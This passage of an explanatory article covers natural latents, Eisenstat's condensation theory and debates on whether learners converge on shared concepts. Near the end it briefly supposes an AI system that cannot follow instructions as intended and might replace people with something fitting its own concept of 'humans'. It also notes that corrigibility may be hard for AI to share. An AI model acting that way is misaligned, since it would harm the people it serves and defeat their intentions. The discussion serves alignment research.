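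While investigating the counterexamples, Wentworth and Lorell thought there was a more than 80% chance that the flaw was fatal to a large part of their theory. It turned out to affect less of the theory than they feared. The translation theorem uses the strong form of redundancy and does not depend on resampling. Resampling also works if the errors are measured with the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead. This measure compares two distributions with their average, so it counts outcomes that are common in either one. Each new error is then at most five times the sum of the old ones.

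Lorell's *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic* (2026) then gave a computer-checked proof of the original conjecture for KL divergence. Others extended the result to any number of observables, with a bound that depends on that number. They also showed that the factor for two observables cannot be lower than 1.948, slightly above the worst case in Harwood and Gillen's searches.

The proof limits the total error but not each error separately, and a stronger version that does not allow the mediation error to rise is false. The AI model Claude Opus 5 produced a counterexample using the two bits that differ 10% of the time. Its weak latent reveals X₁ with a probability of one in ten and is otherwise blank, which gives a mediation error of 0.478 bits and a redundancy error of 0.047 bits. The stronger version rules out a constant as a replacement because its mediation error is higher,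 at 0.531 bits. The best remaining strong latent is X₁, whose redundancy error of 0.469 bits is ten times that of the weak latent. If the weak latent reveals X₁ with a probability of one in a hundred, the factor is a hundred. Someone who needs one condition to hold very precisely may therefore lose that precision by switching to a strong latent, even though the total error stays bounded.

### Information a model contains but does not use

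When the theorem applies, Bob's latents contain the information needed to work out Alice's concept, but his model need not have a variable for the concept or ever compute it. Bob's latent can even be X₁ itself. For example, if a system predicts the later frames of a video directly from the earlier ones, the earlier frames count as its latent. They determine every concept visible in them, such as a cat, whether or not the system ever groups pixels into objects.

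*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* warns that low conditional entropy may not mean that one variable determines another in any other sense. If the concept has a finite number of values, the best guess of its value from the other variable is wrong with probability at most half the conditional entropy in bits. A conditional entropy of 0.081 bits therefore limits the error rate to about 4%. But this rate is an average, and all of the errors could fall in the rare situations that matter most.

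A simulation of every molecule in a gas determines the temperature, since anyone could calculate it from the molecules' speeds. The simulation represents the temperature only if one of its variables, or some simple combination of them, follows the temperature as the gas heats and cools. Even then, the simulation might not use that variable. For example, it could write the temperature to a log file that it never reads, and changing the number in the file would not change any prediction.

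An agent's goal has to affect its choices, so the agent must use the concept that the goal refers to. Suppose an agent that keeps a room at 20 °C replaces its model of heat with a model of molecules. Temperature is a function of the molecules in the new model, but the agent will keep the room at 20 °C only if something connects that function to the part of the agent that ranks plans. The theorem shows that the function exists, but the designer or the agent still has to make the connection.

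Wentworth and Lorell give informal reasons to expect natural latents inside real systems. Having to predict one observable from another through a narrow internal channel favors passing along the smallest mediator, and having to cope with the loss of any single input favors tracking the information that all the inputs share. Both reasons depend on the limits under which the system learned, since a system with enough memory to keep every frame of the video could predict well without doing either.

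## Condensation: splitting a model into many shared concepts

The translation theorem treats everything in an agent's model as one latent, but a model of a single room contains many concepts, and these are relevant to different observations. Suppose three cameras photograph a room at the same moment. All three photographs show whether it is day or night. The first two also show a cat, which is either black or white. Each photograph also shows one detail that the others don't, such as whether a drawer is open. These five features are independent, and each has two equally likely values.

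No latent exactly meets both of Wentworth and Lorell's conditions for all three photographs. The only fact that all three show is whether it is day or night. A latent with only that fact leaves the first two photographs dependent on each other, because both also show the cat's color. Adding the color to the latent would explain that dependence, but the third photograph doesn't show the color. Either latent has an error of one bit, even though nothing in the scene is vague or noisy.

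Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, handles such cases by allowing a separate latent for each set of observables that have something in common.

### Latents with labels

Each latent in a condensation has a label, the set of observables it contributes to. The photographs require five latents. The time of day has the label {1, 2, 3}, the cat's color has {1, 2}, and the private details have {1}, {2} and {3}. The latents whose labels include a given photograph must together be enough to reconstruct it.

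Abram Demski's review of the theory, *Condensation* (2025), explains the purpose of the labels with the example of an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions, and a clerk looks up the answers in notebooks. Each notebook has tags for the questions it helps to answer. The clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of the visitor's questions, and the system is judged only by how little text the clerk has to fetch. A notebook on differential equations, for example, would have tags for both fluid mechanics and population dynamics. If each subject had its own copy of the equations instead, the clerk would fetch them twice for a visitor who asked about both.

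Condensation differs from ordinary compression, which aims only to make the total description short. *Condensation* (Harwood, 2026), a close reading of Eisenstat's definitions, starts from the fact that the joint entropy of several variables is a lower limit on the average length of a code for them. A good compression program comes close to this limit, but someone who wants one fact from the file usually has to unpack all of it.

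Eisenstat calls the observables "given variables" because they don't have to be raw observations. Dividing observations into variables already requires some concepts, and the given variables can be concepts that an agent has come to rely on. Demski suggests thinking of the given variables as questions that interest the agent.

### The conditioned score

One latent is above another if its label contains the other's whole label and at least one more observable. The conditioned score χ measures the cost of a query Q, which is any set of observables that someone might ask about:

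χ(Q) = Σ H(Λ_S | latents above Λ_S), with the sum running over the labels S that include any member of Q.

The score counts only what each latent adds to those above it. Similarly, a notebook on fluid mechanics doesn't need to cover differential equations, because the clerk always fetches the notebook that covers them too.

No model can score below H(X_Q), the joint entropy of the observables in the query, because the latents that the score counts are enough to reconstruct those observables. The excess over this minimum has two parts, and neither can be negative:

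χ(Q) − H(X_Q) = dependence among the counted latents that the latents above them don't explain + H(counted latents | X_Q).

These correspond to the mediation and redundancy errors of a natural latent. Three ways of organizing the photographs show how each part arises, with all scores in bits:

| Photographs in the query | Minimum | One latent for everything | One latent per photograph | Five labelled latents |
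|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 and 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 5 |

If a model stores everything in a single latent, it has to read all of it even when a query needs only part. If each photograph has its own latent, the time of day is stored in every one, and the model reads it repeatedly when a query needs several photographs. To score well on every query, a model has to store each shared fact once, under a label that lists exactly the observables that reveal it.

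The score would not have this effect if visitors asked only one question at a time, because duplicates would then carry no penalty. Demski grants that the rules about multiple questions and fetching every tagged notebook are hard to justify except by the results they make possible. Like conditional entropy, the score does not count the computation needed to answer a question.

### Thirty-six points in four clusters

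A larger example has 36 points on a plane as its observables. The points form four clusters, and the clusters form two groups, with the clusters in each group fairly close together. All four clusters have roughly the same shape, which may be round or stretched along either diagonal. Three common kinds of model could describe these points equally well:

- An autoregressive model predicts each point from all the earlier ones. What is new in each point is a latent that contributes to that point and to every later one.
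- A single-vector model, such as a generative adversarial network, turns one random vector into all 36 points at once, so it has one latent that contributes to everything.
- A hierarchical model has a latent for the shape, one for the center of each group, one for the center of each cluster, and one for each point's position within its cluster.

A simplified version makes the scores easy to calculate. Ignore the shape, put nine points in each cluster, and describe each point's location by six digits. The first two digits are the same throughout a group, the next two are the same throughout a cluster, and the last two belong to the point alone. All 36 points then contain 4 + 8 + 72 = 84 digits of information. The scores, in digits, are:

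| Query | Minimum | Autoregressive | Single vector | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First point | 6 | 6 | 84 | 6 |
| Last point | 6 | 84 | 84 | 6 |
| All nine points in the last point's cluster | 22 | 84 | 84 | 22 |
| All 36 points | 84 | 84 | 84 | 84 |

All three models compress the whole data set equally well and perform differently only on the smaller queries. Only the hierarchical model contains anything we would call a cluster.

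With real points, the hierarchical model scores well but not perfectly. A single point carries almost no information about whether the clusters are round, yet a query about that point uses up to 1.6 bits on a shape latent. A point also gives only a rough estimate of its cluster's center. Condensation therefore works best when a few observations are enough to estimate each latent precisely.

The score ranks models but gives no procedure for finding a good one. With 36 observables, there are nearly 69 billion possible labels, although a sensible model uses almost none of them.

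### Perfect condensations and what they share

A condensation is perfect if its score equals the minimum for every query. Both parts of the excess must then be zero, and Eisenstat proved that this happens exactly when two conditions hold:

- Every observable in a latent's label is enough by itself to determine the latent.
- Given the latents above it, each latent is independent of all the others except those below it.

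Some observables have no perfect condensation. One example is a staircase lamp with two switches, which is on when exactly one switch is up. Each switch is equally likely to be up or down. Any two of the three facts (the switches' positions and the state of the lamp) are independent, so no two of them have anything in common to put in a shared latent. Three separate latents take 3 bits, but the three facts together contain only 2, because any two determine the third. If the lamp instead uses the switches' latents, the query about all three facts takes the correct 2 bits, but the query about the lamp alone takes 2 bits rather than 1.

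Two agents can have perfect condensations of the same observables without their latents matching one by one. Alice might describe the photographs with the time of day and the cat's color. Bob might use the time of day and whether the cat stands out, as a white cat does at night and a black cat does by day. Bob's latents also give the minimum score for every query. But someone who knows only whether the cat stands out learns nothing about its color, so H(color | stands out) is 1 bit.

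Eisenstat's theorem matches a latent with its counterpart only when each is combined with all the latents above it. Bob's two shared latents together determine Alice's two, and vice versa. The time of day has no latents above it, so it matches on its own. If Alice has a goal about the cat's color, her successor's model must also supply the time of day to determine whether she has reached the goal.

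Another observation can separate a concept from this context. Suppose a fourth camera takes a close-up with a flash, which shows the cat's color but not the time of day. The color now contributes to photographs 1, 2 and 4. A latent labeled with those three photographs can't represent whether the cat stands out, because the fourth photograph doesn't reveal it. Every perfect condensation must therefore have a latent that is equivalent to the cat's color alone. An agent that wants a concept to survive by itself has reason to look for observations that show it in different surroundings.

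### The objectivity theorem

Exact matches are too much to expect from real data, so Eisenstat's objectivity theorem covers condensations that are only roughly perfect. It applies the argument about the pipe repeatedly. Suppose that one of Alice's latents, Λᴬ, can be worked out from either of two groups of Bob's latents, B and C. Each group must include every latent above its members. Then

H(Λᴬ | B ∩ C) ≤ H(Λᴬ | B) + H(Λᴬ | C) + I(B; C | B ∩ C),

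where B ∩ C contains the latents that belong to both groups, and the last term is the information that the groups share beyond that overlap. This is the main theorem about natural latents, with the overlap as the mediator.

With the original three photographs, the argument for the time of day is short:

1. Photograph 1 shows the time of day, so Bob's latents that contribute to photograph 1 determine it.
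2. Photograph 3 also shows it, so Bob's latents that contribute to photograph 3 determine it too.
3. The only latent in both groups is the one with the label {1, 2, 3}, so that latent alone determines the time of day.

For the cat's color, Alice has to use photographs 1 and 2. Bob's latents labeled {1, 2} and {1, 2, 3} both contribute to these photographs, so both remain in the overlap. Every photograph of the cat also shows the time of day, so she can't remove the {1, 2, 3} latent by comparing more groups.

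In a larger model, Alice may need to compare many groups to narrow down Bob's latents, and each comparison adds errors to the bound. The theorem lets her stop early, with a set of Bob's latents slightly larger than the set of exact counterparts. This is useful when some of the information about a concept is spread across neighboring concepts in Bob's model.

The theorem still requires the agents to agree on the observables. Shared details that Bob's model leaves unexplained, such as the wallpaper pattern, still weaken the guarantee because they add to the last term of the bound.

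### Converting condensations into natural latents and back

Research in 2026 showed how closely the two theories are related. If every query's score is within ε bits of the minimum, then for any group of observables, all the latents that contribute to at least two of them together explain the dependence within the group with an error of at most ε. These latents can also be recovered together, to within ε bits, if any one of the observables is missing.

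For a pair of observables, losing one leaves only the other, so the collection is an approximate natural latent. A good condensation therefore contains a natural latent for every pair. For photographs 1 and 3, that latent is the time of day, and for photographs 1 and 2, it is the time of day combined with the cat's color.

Larger groups need an extra condition. The latents that contribute to every observable in the group form a natural latent if the remaining latents in the collection add almost nothing to them. This condition fails for the three photographs because the cat's color appears in only two of them.

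Conversely, any natural latent with errors of at most ε gives a simple condensation whose scores are within 2ε of the minimum. In this condensation, the natural latent contributes to every observable, and each observable serves as its own private latent. The error doubles because each score includes both a mediation error and a redundancy error. Eisenstat's theorem then implies, as a special case, that two natural latents over the same observables determine each other, since neither has anything above it in its condensation.

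### Latents that take many observations to identify

A latent often takes many observations to identify. With the die that is either fair or loaded, a query about a single roll requires 0.91 bits more than the minimum, while a query about a hundred rolls requires almost no extra bits.

Almost perfect condensation, which Eisenstat introduced later, disregards the small queries. A latent need only be recoverable from any sufficiently large number of the observables in its label, but the latents must still be nearly independent given those above them. The number of latents involved is also limited, because each one that has to be ruled out adds to the error. If the conditioned score is low on all sufficiently large queries, the recovery and independence conditions hold. The converse is guaranteed only if recovery works in more cases than the definition requires.

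Eisenstat's example has many dice with unknown biases, and each observable is the sum of one roll from each of two dice. No single sum reveals a die's bias, but many sums together do, as long as each die contributes to enough sums and no two dice contribute to almost the same ones.

How closely two almost perfect condensations correspond depends on whether their labels are well separated. Labels are well separated if, for any two of them, at least one contains many observables that the other lacks. If both models have well-separated labels, their latents should match one to one. If only one does, the latents of the other fall into groups, and each group matches one latent of the well-separated model. If neither does, a small set of latents in one model still determines each latent in the other. Eisenstat has described these results without publishing full proofs, and the one-to-one match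 may need the further assumption that every latent is necessary.

Good separation is hard to achieve in ordinary scenes. Suppose one latent gives the shape of a tree, and another gives the shape of one of its branches. We can't know the shape of the whole tree without looking near the branch, so observations of the branch should also count as observations of the tree. But to keep the two concepts separate, we should be able to identify the tree without those observations. Both requirements can hold if the branch is tiny compared with the tree, but not if it is a third of the tree's size.

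Without good separation, two models can satisfy the independence condition exactly and still have different latents. Suppose a random walker takes 1,024 steps, each to the left or the right with equal probability, and the observables are the positions after each step. Alice's latent for the whole walk is the position after 512 steps. Given that position, the two halves of the walk are independent, so she can divide each half in the same way and continue down to single steps. Bob does the same but first divides the walk after 500 steps. His model also satisfies the condition, but none of his latents has to correspond to Alice's first one.

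Bob can still estimate Alice's latent well. Before he knows anything about the walk, her latent, the position after 512 steps, has a standard deviation of 22.6 steps. Knowing the position after 500 steps reduces this to 3.5, and also knowing the position after 520 steps reduces it to 2.2. A few of his latents together can therefore approximate one of hers. Physicists face a similar situation when they describe a magnet at several scales, since different ways of averaging over small regions give different variables. Eisenstat considers it an open question how far the objectivity theorem can relate such descriptions.

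### Programs in place of probabilities

Condensation also has an algorithmic version, which replaces random variables with fixed strings of data and entropy with the length of programs. *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* describes a simple form, in which a main program looks up information in a list of other strings to produce all the data. To score a query, one deletes as many strings as possible while the program still gets the relevant data right, then adds up the lengths of what remains.

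In one example, the data is an image of two red squares on a black background. A good model has a main program, a string that describes a red square in general, and a string for each particular square. Producing one red pixel takes the main program, the general string, and the string for the square that contains the pixel, which is a lot of text for one pixel. Producing all the pixels of that square takes the same text, so the score for the whole square is close to the minimum.

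This form handles facts smaller than a bit poorly. In a long random sequence in which 70% of the digits are ones, each digit contains only 0.88 bits of information on average, but a separate string for it has to be at least one bit long. The model must either ignore the 70% pattern or combine digits into batches, in which case answering a question about one digit requires reading a whole batch. Eisenstat suggests having the main program assign probabilities to the other strings and using those probabilities, instead of the strings' actual lengths, to calculate how many bits each one counts for. A one would then count for 0.51 bits and a zero for 1.74 bits.

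Like the theorem about shortest descriptions, the algorithmic version does not require two agents to agree on probabilities. Existing proofs that the agents' latents correspond cover only two small arrangements of latents. Unlike the earlier theorem, these proofs don't assume that either agent's description is nearly as short as possible. They do assume that the strings are nearly independent given the strings above them, and the chemist who considers water an element would still fail that condition.

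### Concepts that split or merge

Condensation describes more precisely what happens when a concept splits. Suppose Alice's old model had one latent for "the look of the room", which combined the time of day with the cat's color, and her new model has a latent for each. Photographs 1 and 2 each reveal the old latent, so the new latents that contribute to both photographs determine it. A goal about the look of the room can therefore be translated without loss into a goal about the combination of the two new latents.

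Heat and temperature are a harder case. If every measurement used the same amount of water, temperature and the amount of heat would rise and fall together, and a model with one latent for both would get the best possible score. Measurements on different amounts of water separate the two, so a good model needs two latents. The old concept was equivalent to either of them on the old measurements. The objectivity theorem guarantees that the old concept's value can be recovered for those measurements, but it doesn't determine whether a goal about "degree of heat" should now refer to heat or temperature.

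When concepts merge, a distinction can disappear. Condensation limits how often this happens. If several observables reveal a distinction but no shared latent in the new model contains it, the model has to store it separately for each observable, which raises its score. A model that condenses the data well must therefore keep the distinction in some shared latent, even if it has no separate concept for it. Aristotle's contrast between natural and violent motion survives in this way. Modern physics applies the same laws to dropped and thrown stones, but a full description of the motion still shows which stone was thrown.

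## Whether different learners would form the same concepts

The theorems about natural latents and condensations guarantee a match between two models only if the models meet certain conditions. They don't show that a brain or a neural network would form a model that meets those conditions, or that its concepts would include the ones people care about. One argument that learners do converge is based on the environment, which leaves only a few quantities predictable, and another is based on the limits of the learner.

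In their critical review, Jenner, Lang and Chan break the claim that learners converge into four parts:

- Most learners draw their concepts from the same fairly small pool.
- The pool is roughly discrete, so its concepts don't shade into one another.
- A general-purpose learner can acquire any concept in the pool once it becomes relevant, as someone who has never seen snow can learn the concept from a few examples.
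- People and machine learning systems both belong to this group of learners.

The claim about discreteness is easy to overlook. A learner could track a gear's speed of rotation and its temperature separately, or only some weighted sum of the two. If every choice of weights worked equally well, two learners would almost never choose the same one. Redundancy doesn't rule this out, because any patch of the gear reveals the weighted sum as well as it reveals the temperature. Jenner, Lang and Chan found no theorem that rules it out either. Condensation, which appeared two years after their review, gives a partial answer, because a thermometer reading would separate the temperature from the rotation. The flash photograph separated the cat's color from the time of day in the same way.

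### What chaos leaves predictable

Wentworth gives a version of the argument from the environment in *Maybe Insensitive Functions are a Natural Ontology Generator?* The positions and velocities of billiard balls bouncing around in a box have infinitely many digits, and with each collision, later digits begin to affect where the balls go. No measurement captures all the digits, so even a superintelligence's predictions about individual balls soon become worthless. Energy remains predictable because collisions conserve it and don't magnify small errors in measuring it. Any observer who wants to predict the balls far ahead therefore has to use energy or something equivalent.

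A simpler chaotic system shows how quickly the information disappears. Take a number between 0 and 1, and at each step double it and drop any whole part. In binary, this deletes the first digit after the point and moves the others one place left. Someone who has measured the number to 30 binary digits can predict the leading digit for 29 steps and then knows nothing about it. Measuring a billion times as precisely extends the prediction by only 30 steps.

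Most functions behave this way, even without chaotic physics. Suppose a function turns a million input bits into one output bit, and someone chose the output for each possible input by flipping a coin. A person who knows the whole function and all but 50 of the input bits is left with 2⁵⁰ possible inputs. Almost exactly half of these give an output of 1, so the 999,950 known bits provide less than a quadrillionth of a bit of information about the output.

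A majority vote is one of the rare functions that are insensitive to a few missing inputs. If a million people vote at random, someone who knows all but 50 of the votes will name the wrong winner only about 0.2% of the time. Wentworth proposes that natural concepts are insensitive functions like this one, because an observer always misses something and can't use functions that need every input. He doesn't have a general description of which functions are insensitive.

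One commenter pointed out that a conserved quantity can still be sensitive to small details. Imagine a long row of coins showing random heads and tails, where an even number of coins flip at every step. Whether the number of heads is odd or even never changes, and after many steps this is the only fact about the original row that still helps predict the current one. But an observer who misses a single coin can't tell whether the number is odd or even, and an observer who knows which it is can work out the last coin from all the others. This fact therefore fails both conditions for a natural latent. For the argument to work, a quantity has to last and also be visible from a partial view of the system.

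### The Telephone Theorem

Wentworth's Telephone Theorem is a related claim about information that travels a long way. It is named after the children's game in which players whisper a message down a line. Jenner, Lang and Chan published the first complete proof.

The theorem concerns a Markov chain X₀ → X₁ → X₂ → …, where X₀ could be the state of a gear and the later variables could be the states of larger and larger shells around it. Any influence the gear has on distant things must pass through every shell. Now define

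fₙ(Xₙ) = P(X₀|Xₙ),

the probabilities that someone who sees only Xₙ should assign to the possible values of X₀. This summary contains everything that Xₙ reveals about X₀. The theorem says that as *n* increases, the summary converges to a limit. In other words, the chance of a noticeable difference between fₙ(Xₙ) and the limit shrinks to zero.

The proof tracks the mutual information I(X₀; Xₙ):

1. A link can't pass on more information about X₀ than it received, so I(X₀; Xₙ) never increases. It also can't fall below zero, so it eventually levels off.
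2. Choose a link *n* so far along that any later link *m* has lost almost nothing more. The small loss, I(X₀; Xₙ) − I(X₀; Xₘ), equals the information that Xₙ would add about X₀ for someone who already knew Xₘ.
3. Someone who sees both links should therefore assign nearly the same probabilities to X₀ as someone who sees only Xₘ.
4. Someone who sees both should also assign exactly the same probabilities as someone who sees only Xₙ, because everything Xₘ reveals about X₀ came through Xₙ.
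5. The summaries at *n* and *m* are therefore nearly equal, and they converge.

For example, suppose a message contains two random bits, and each link copies one perfectly but flips the other 1% of the time. The unreliable bit is right 91% of the time after 10 links, 57% after 100, and almost exactly half the time after 500. Wentworth concludes that, in the long run, a chain either conserves a piece of information perfectly or loses it completely.

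He valued this result because it suggested a practical way to look for natural concepts. Suppose we want to describe how one part of a wooden chair depends on another. If the two parts contain 100 small patches in total and each patch has ten possible states, a full table of probabilities has 10¹⁰⁰ entries. Looking for quantities that are exactly equal in both parts only requires solving equations, which is hard but may be feasible.

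### What the theorem leaves out

Jenner, Lang and Chan think the theorem shows less than Wentworth suggested, because it describes an infinite limit, while most useful concepts matter at moderate distances. A gear's rotation is important to someone standing a few feet away, even though it is irrelevant in another galaxy. Similarly, the unreliable bit is still good evidence after 10 links, even though it vanishes in the limit.

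The theorem also doesn't show that the surviving summary is small, since a chain that copied everything perfectly would satisfy the theorem. Wentworth wrote that the existence of small summaries was "basically proven", but later agreed that this was too strong.

A different choice of shells may also give a different limit. To avoid this, Wentworth replaced the chain with a form of redundancy. If we repeatedly resample one variable at a time, any information about the original values that survives must have been present in more than one place. According to an informal argument, this information includes whatever survives along any chain, so the choice of shells would no longer matter.

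Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, questioned Wentworth about this work and found that his main theorem about repeated resampling applied only to infinitely many variables. Soares also constructed a case in which the infinite result was not the limit of the finite ones. The theorem therefore supported no conclusions about a concept like "window", because there are only finitely many windows. Wentworth acknowledged that he had underestimated how hard it would be to extend his results to finite cases. The later theorem about natural latents avoids this problem because it needs only two observables and gives explicit error bounds.

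Soares also criticized Wentworth's use of the generalized Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem. The theorem says that if a sparsely connected system has a small summary containing all its information about certain underlying parameters, then most of the system follows a mathematically convenient type of distribution. Soares objected that the small summary was what needed explaining. A few facts may account for all the dependence between distant things, but that doesn't mean you can learn much about those facts from a local observation. Wentworth agreed that this was a large gap. The theory of natural latents makes the missing assumption explicit as the redundancy condition, but doesn't show that it usually holds.

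Jenner, Lang and Chan's concern about the choice of variables is harder to dismiss. Suppose two particles on a line are either both to the left of zero or both to the right. Either particle's position is enough to determine which side they are on, so this information is redundant. But physicists could equally well describe the pair by its center of mass and the distance between the particles, and then only the center of mass determines the side.

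Wentworth replied that the local structure of the universe strongly favors some variables over others. An agent's sensors receive data from particular places and don't by default mix distant places into one reading. How the agent encodes the data from each place makes no difference to the theory. Jenner was not fully convinced, because a center of mass is a reasonable variable even though it combines many places. Wentworth's reply works fairly well for sensory data, but less well when the given variables of a condensation are themselves learned concepts.

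### Limits on the learner

Even if the environment contains good concepts, a learner needs some reason to use them. *Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay that argues against the natural abstraction hypothesis, includes a game in which limited memory provides this reason. An agent moves a cursor around a grid of 36 pixels, each black or white, and can flip the pixel under the cursor. Its score is the number of black pixels in the top half plus the number of white pixels in the bottom half.

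A program with plenty of memory can get a perfect score by storing a separate rule for each pixel. A training process that penalizes long programs would instead favor a program with one rule for the top half and another for the bottom half. This shorter program has concepts of the two halves, which the longer one doesn't need.

Limited memory is one of several constraints that might push learners toward the same concepts. Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that narrow internal channels might have a similar effect. Wentworth has also suggested a counting argument about a network's internal interfaces, the signals its parts pass to one another. Some interfaces require less of the parts on either side, so more networks can use them successfully.

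Suppose a network has two parts with 20 on-off settings each. One interface works if 5 settings in each part have the right values, which leaves 30 settings free. Another needs 8 in each part, which leaves 24 free. So 2⁶, or 64, times as many working networks have the first interface as the second. A process that chose among these networks at random would pick the first interface about 98% of the time. With billions of settings, a small difference in requirements could make it almost certain to pick the interface that needs fewer.

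The argument gives no reason to prefer one of two equally undemanding interfaces, such as one in which a signal means "cat" when it is on and one in which it means "cat" when it is off. This is harmless, because anyone can translate between them. A more worrying problem is that real training moves step by step from a particular starting point instead of picking working networks at random, and Wentworth grants that his premise about the majority of networks might be false. The least demanding interface also depends on the task, so networks with different tasks could form different ones. People also combine and divide their concepts differently in different contexts, so a human concept may not match any fixed interface.

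The claim that learners converge lacks a selection theorem, a proof that systems under a given kind of pressure develop a given property. When Jenner, Lang and Chan wrote their review in 2023, no such theorem supported any part of it. A later reviewer of their work suggested borrowing from learning theory, which studies what a learner can acquire from limited data and computation. The reviewer also warned that two agents might come to believe in the same world but express their beliefs in completely different structures.

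Jenner, Lang and Chan thought that experiments would be more informative than further theorems, and worried that nobody had run a major test in the two years since Wentworth announced his program. Wentworth replied that he was still uncertain about the details that would determine whether an experiment measured the right thing. This is a reasonable defense of early theoretical work, but it means the theory at that stage provided little independent evidence for convergence. In a later retrospective, one of the reviewers stood by the criticisms and still found Wentworth's writing far too optimistic, although the reviewers' direct exchange with him had revealed less disagreement than expected.

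### Sensors, scale and purposes

Learners might converge only because they are alike. *Abstractions are not Natural* argues that two systems will share concepts only if they are similar in four respects:

- Their sensors. A system with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept "blue".
- Their environments. Someone who has never encountered a computer has no concept of a laptop.
- Their limits and the pressures on them. A tarantula could sit through lectures on Bulgarian history without forming a concept of Bulgaria.
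- Their goals. Honeybees recognize the dance that means there are flowers 40 meters away, but people have no such concept unless they study bees.

A defender of the hypothesis could explain away any failure to converge by pointing to one of these differences. But if the hypothesis applies only to systems that are similar in every respect, it comes close to the trivial claim that identical systems form identical concepts.

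Wentworth's reply makes the hypothesis more definite. He accepts that learners need mostly the same environment. They don't need the same sensors, though greater differences take more capability to overcome. People can't see infrared light or radio waves, for example, but both became useful concepts as human science advanced. Learners also don't need similar goals or limits, as long as their circumstances reward fairly general abilities and they acquire them. If such learners failed to converge, Wentworth would count this as evidence against the hypothesis. Less capable learners would use different subsets of the same pool of concepts. The hypothesis would still be hard to test if people decided whether a learner's abilities were "general" only after seeing whether it converged, as they might.

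The honeybee example fits this reply. People needed years of study to understand the dance, so they didn't converge on the concept by default. But they were able to learn it, and the claim about general-purpose learners requires only that ability.

The essay also uses the pixel game to argue that concepts depend on goals. A second agent sees the same board and has the same memory limit, but it gets points for white pixels around the rim and black pixels in the central square. It would form concepts of the rim and the center instead of the two halves. The example is unusual, though, because the pixels start out random. Knowing one part of the board doesn't help predict another, so the only natural latent is a constant, and only the agents' goals can give them a reason to group the pixels.

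Once the agents have acted, the board contains a pattern that an observer can discover. The top row is all black when the first agent has finished and all white when the second has. The middle of the bottom half shows the opposite pattern. An observer who sees only finished boards can tell from either region which agent played, so the agent's identity is a natural latent. The observer also has reason to learn the agents' own concepts in order to describe what each agent does. Human purposes have shaped the world in a similar way. An observer with no use for cars or kosher food would still need these concepts to predict what happens in many cities.

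Another critic objected that pressure is useful to people but might be useless to someone who cares only about the exact position of one molecule in a gas. Wentworth answered that chaos makes this position unpredictable from any realistic measurement, and that pressure, temperature and volume summarize whatever earlier measurements reveal about it. An observer can ignore some of this information but can't choose to have more. The critic concluded that natural concepts are then relative to a set of sensors, which seems to leave little disagreement. The concepts depend on what an observer can measure, but given the measurements, the world determines which summaries predict well.

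This constraint makes some concepts more likely to form than others. Anyone can define the "center of America" as a point that divides the population in half, but the concept predicts almost nothing else, so few minds would form it without a special reason. Pressure helps predict many things, so most minds that study gases would find it. The critic replied that for any summary, however odd, one can define just as many quantities that it predicts. Comparing concepts by how much they predict therefore requires a standard for which quantities count, and that standard may come from the observer.

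A 2026 essay accepts the theorems about natural latents but doubts that most important concepts satisfy their conditions. Different neural networks may resemble one another because they learn from photographs and text that people made. Combining medical scans, satellite images and every other kind of data would not remove the human influence, because people designed all the instruments and chose what to record. The world may also require different concepts at different scales. Physicists have no single set of concepts that works well at every scale, and the equations for one scale don't always turn smoothly into those for the next.

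The same author points out that even successful theories don't strictly imply the ones they replace. Galileo held that falling bodies near the ground accelerate at a constant rate. Newton's theory contradicts this, because gravity weakens with height. But the rate changes by only about 0.003% over a drop of 100 meters, which can fall within a theory's error bounds. Mass is less straightforward because no single relativistic successor has all the properties of Newton's concept, although the successors agree with it numerically at low speeds. An agent whose goal concerned mass might have to choose between the successors.

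Most of these objections concern whether different learners share concepts, not whether one learner keeps its own. An agent that changes its ontology normally keeps the same environment, sensors and records. New instruments can make its old concepts less useful, as radio telescopes might for an astronomer who thinks of a star as a visible point of light, but they don't erase the observations those concepts explained. The dependence on human data also matters less for systems that learn mainly from such data than it would for a system that designed its own instruments and collected its own data.

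### Concepts of value

Learners that share concepts like "tree" and "temperature" may still not share the concepts that people's values depend on. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth traces most of his disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known pessimist about AI risk, to the natural abstraction hypothesis. He imagines a world in which the hypothesis fails so badly that a faithful translation of a human concept would be too long to fit inside an AI system. The system then could not follow instructions as people intended them. If it valued having humans around, it would use its own concept of "humans" and might replace people with something that fit the concept and needed fewer resources. In that world, Wentworth would consider a 99% chance of doom reasonable. He gives a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about this.

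Yudkowsky's response was less sweeping than the view Wentworth attributed to him. He would not be surprised to find recognizable thoughts about electrons in an AI system, since these concern only the natural world. He expects less overlap in concepts about possible actions, and the least in what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. His examples of reflective concepts include "easy to understand" and "appealing", which he contrasts with "apple" and "gluon". A system that never experiences effort might have no single concept of ease. Yudkowsky considers both human values and corrigibility (a system's willingness to let people correct it) heavily reflective.

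It isn't always obvious which concepts are reflective. Yudkowsky listed "marriage" among those that are not, but one commenter objected that people disagree about who is married. After a legal divorce and a Catholic annulment, a priest might say the couple had never been married, while others would say they had.

Another commenter argued that an AI system could learn reflective concepts by modeling people. Human behavior depends on what people value, so a system that predicts behavior well should have variables for those values. It might also represent what people would value after further thought, just as someone predicting students' mistakes on a math problem benefits from knowing the correct answer.

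This argument fits the theory of natural latents. What people find easy to understand depends on human brains, but many people's reactions reveal it, so it could be approximately redundant in a world full of people. Similarly, if only one tree existed, most of its genetic sequence would predict nothing far away, but in a forest of related trees, the shared sequence is a natural latent. Human values are a harder case because they vary more between people than the genome does between trees of one species. Concepts like justice may also depend on social instincts with a long and accidental evolutionary history, which would make them hard to summarize.

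A system powerful enough to simulate people in sufficient physical detail might not need such a summary, because it could predict their behavior without using any human concept. In the pixel game, by contrast, the concept formed because memory was short. The case for shared concepts of value is therefore strongest for systems that must use limited resources to predict people.

### Values that change when people understand them better

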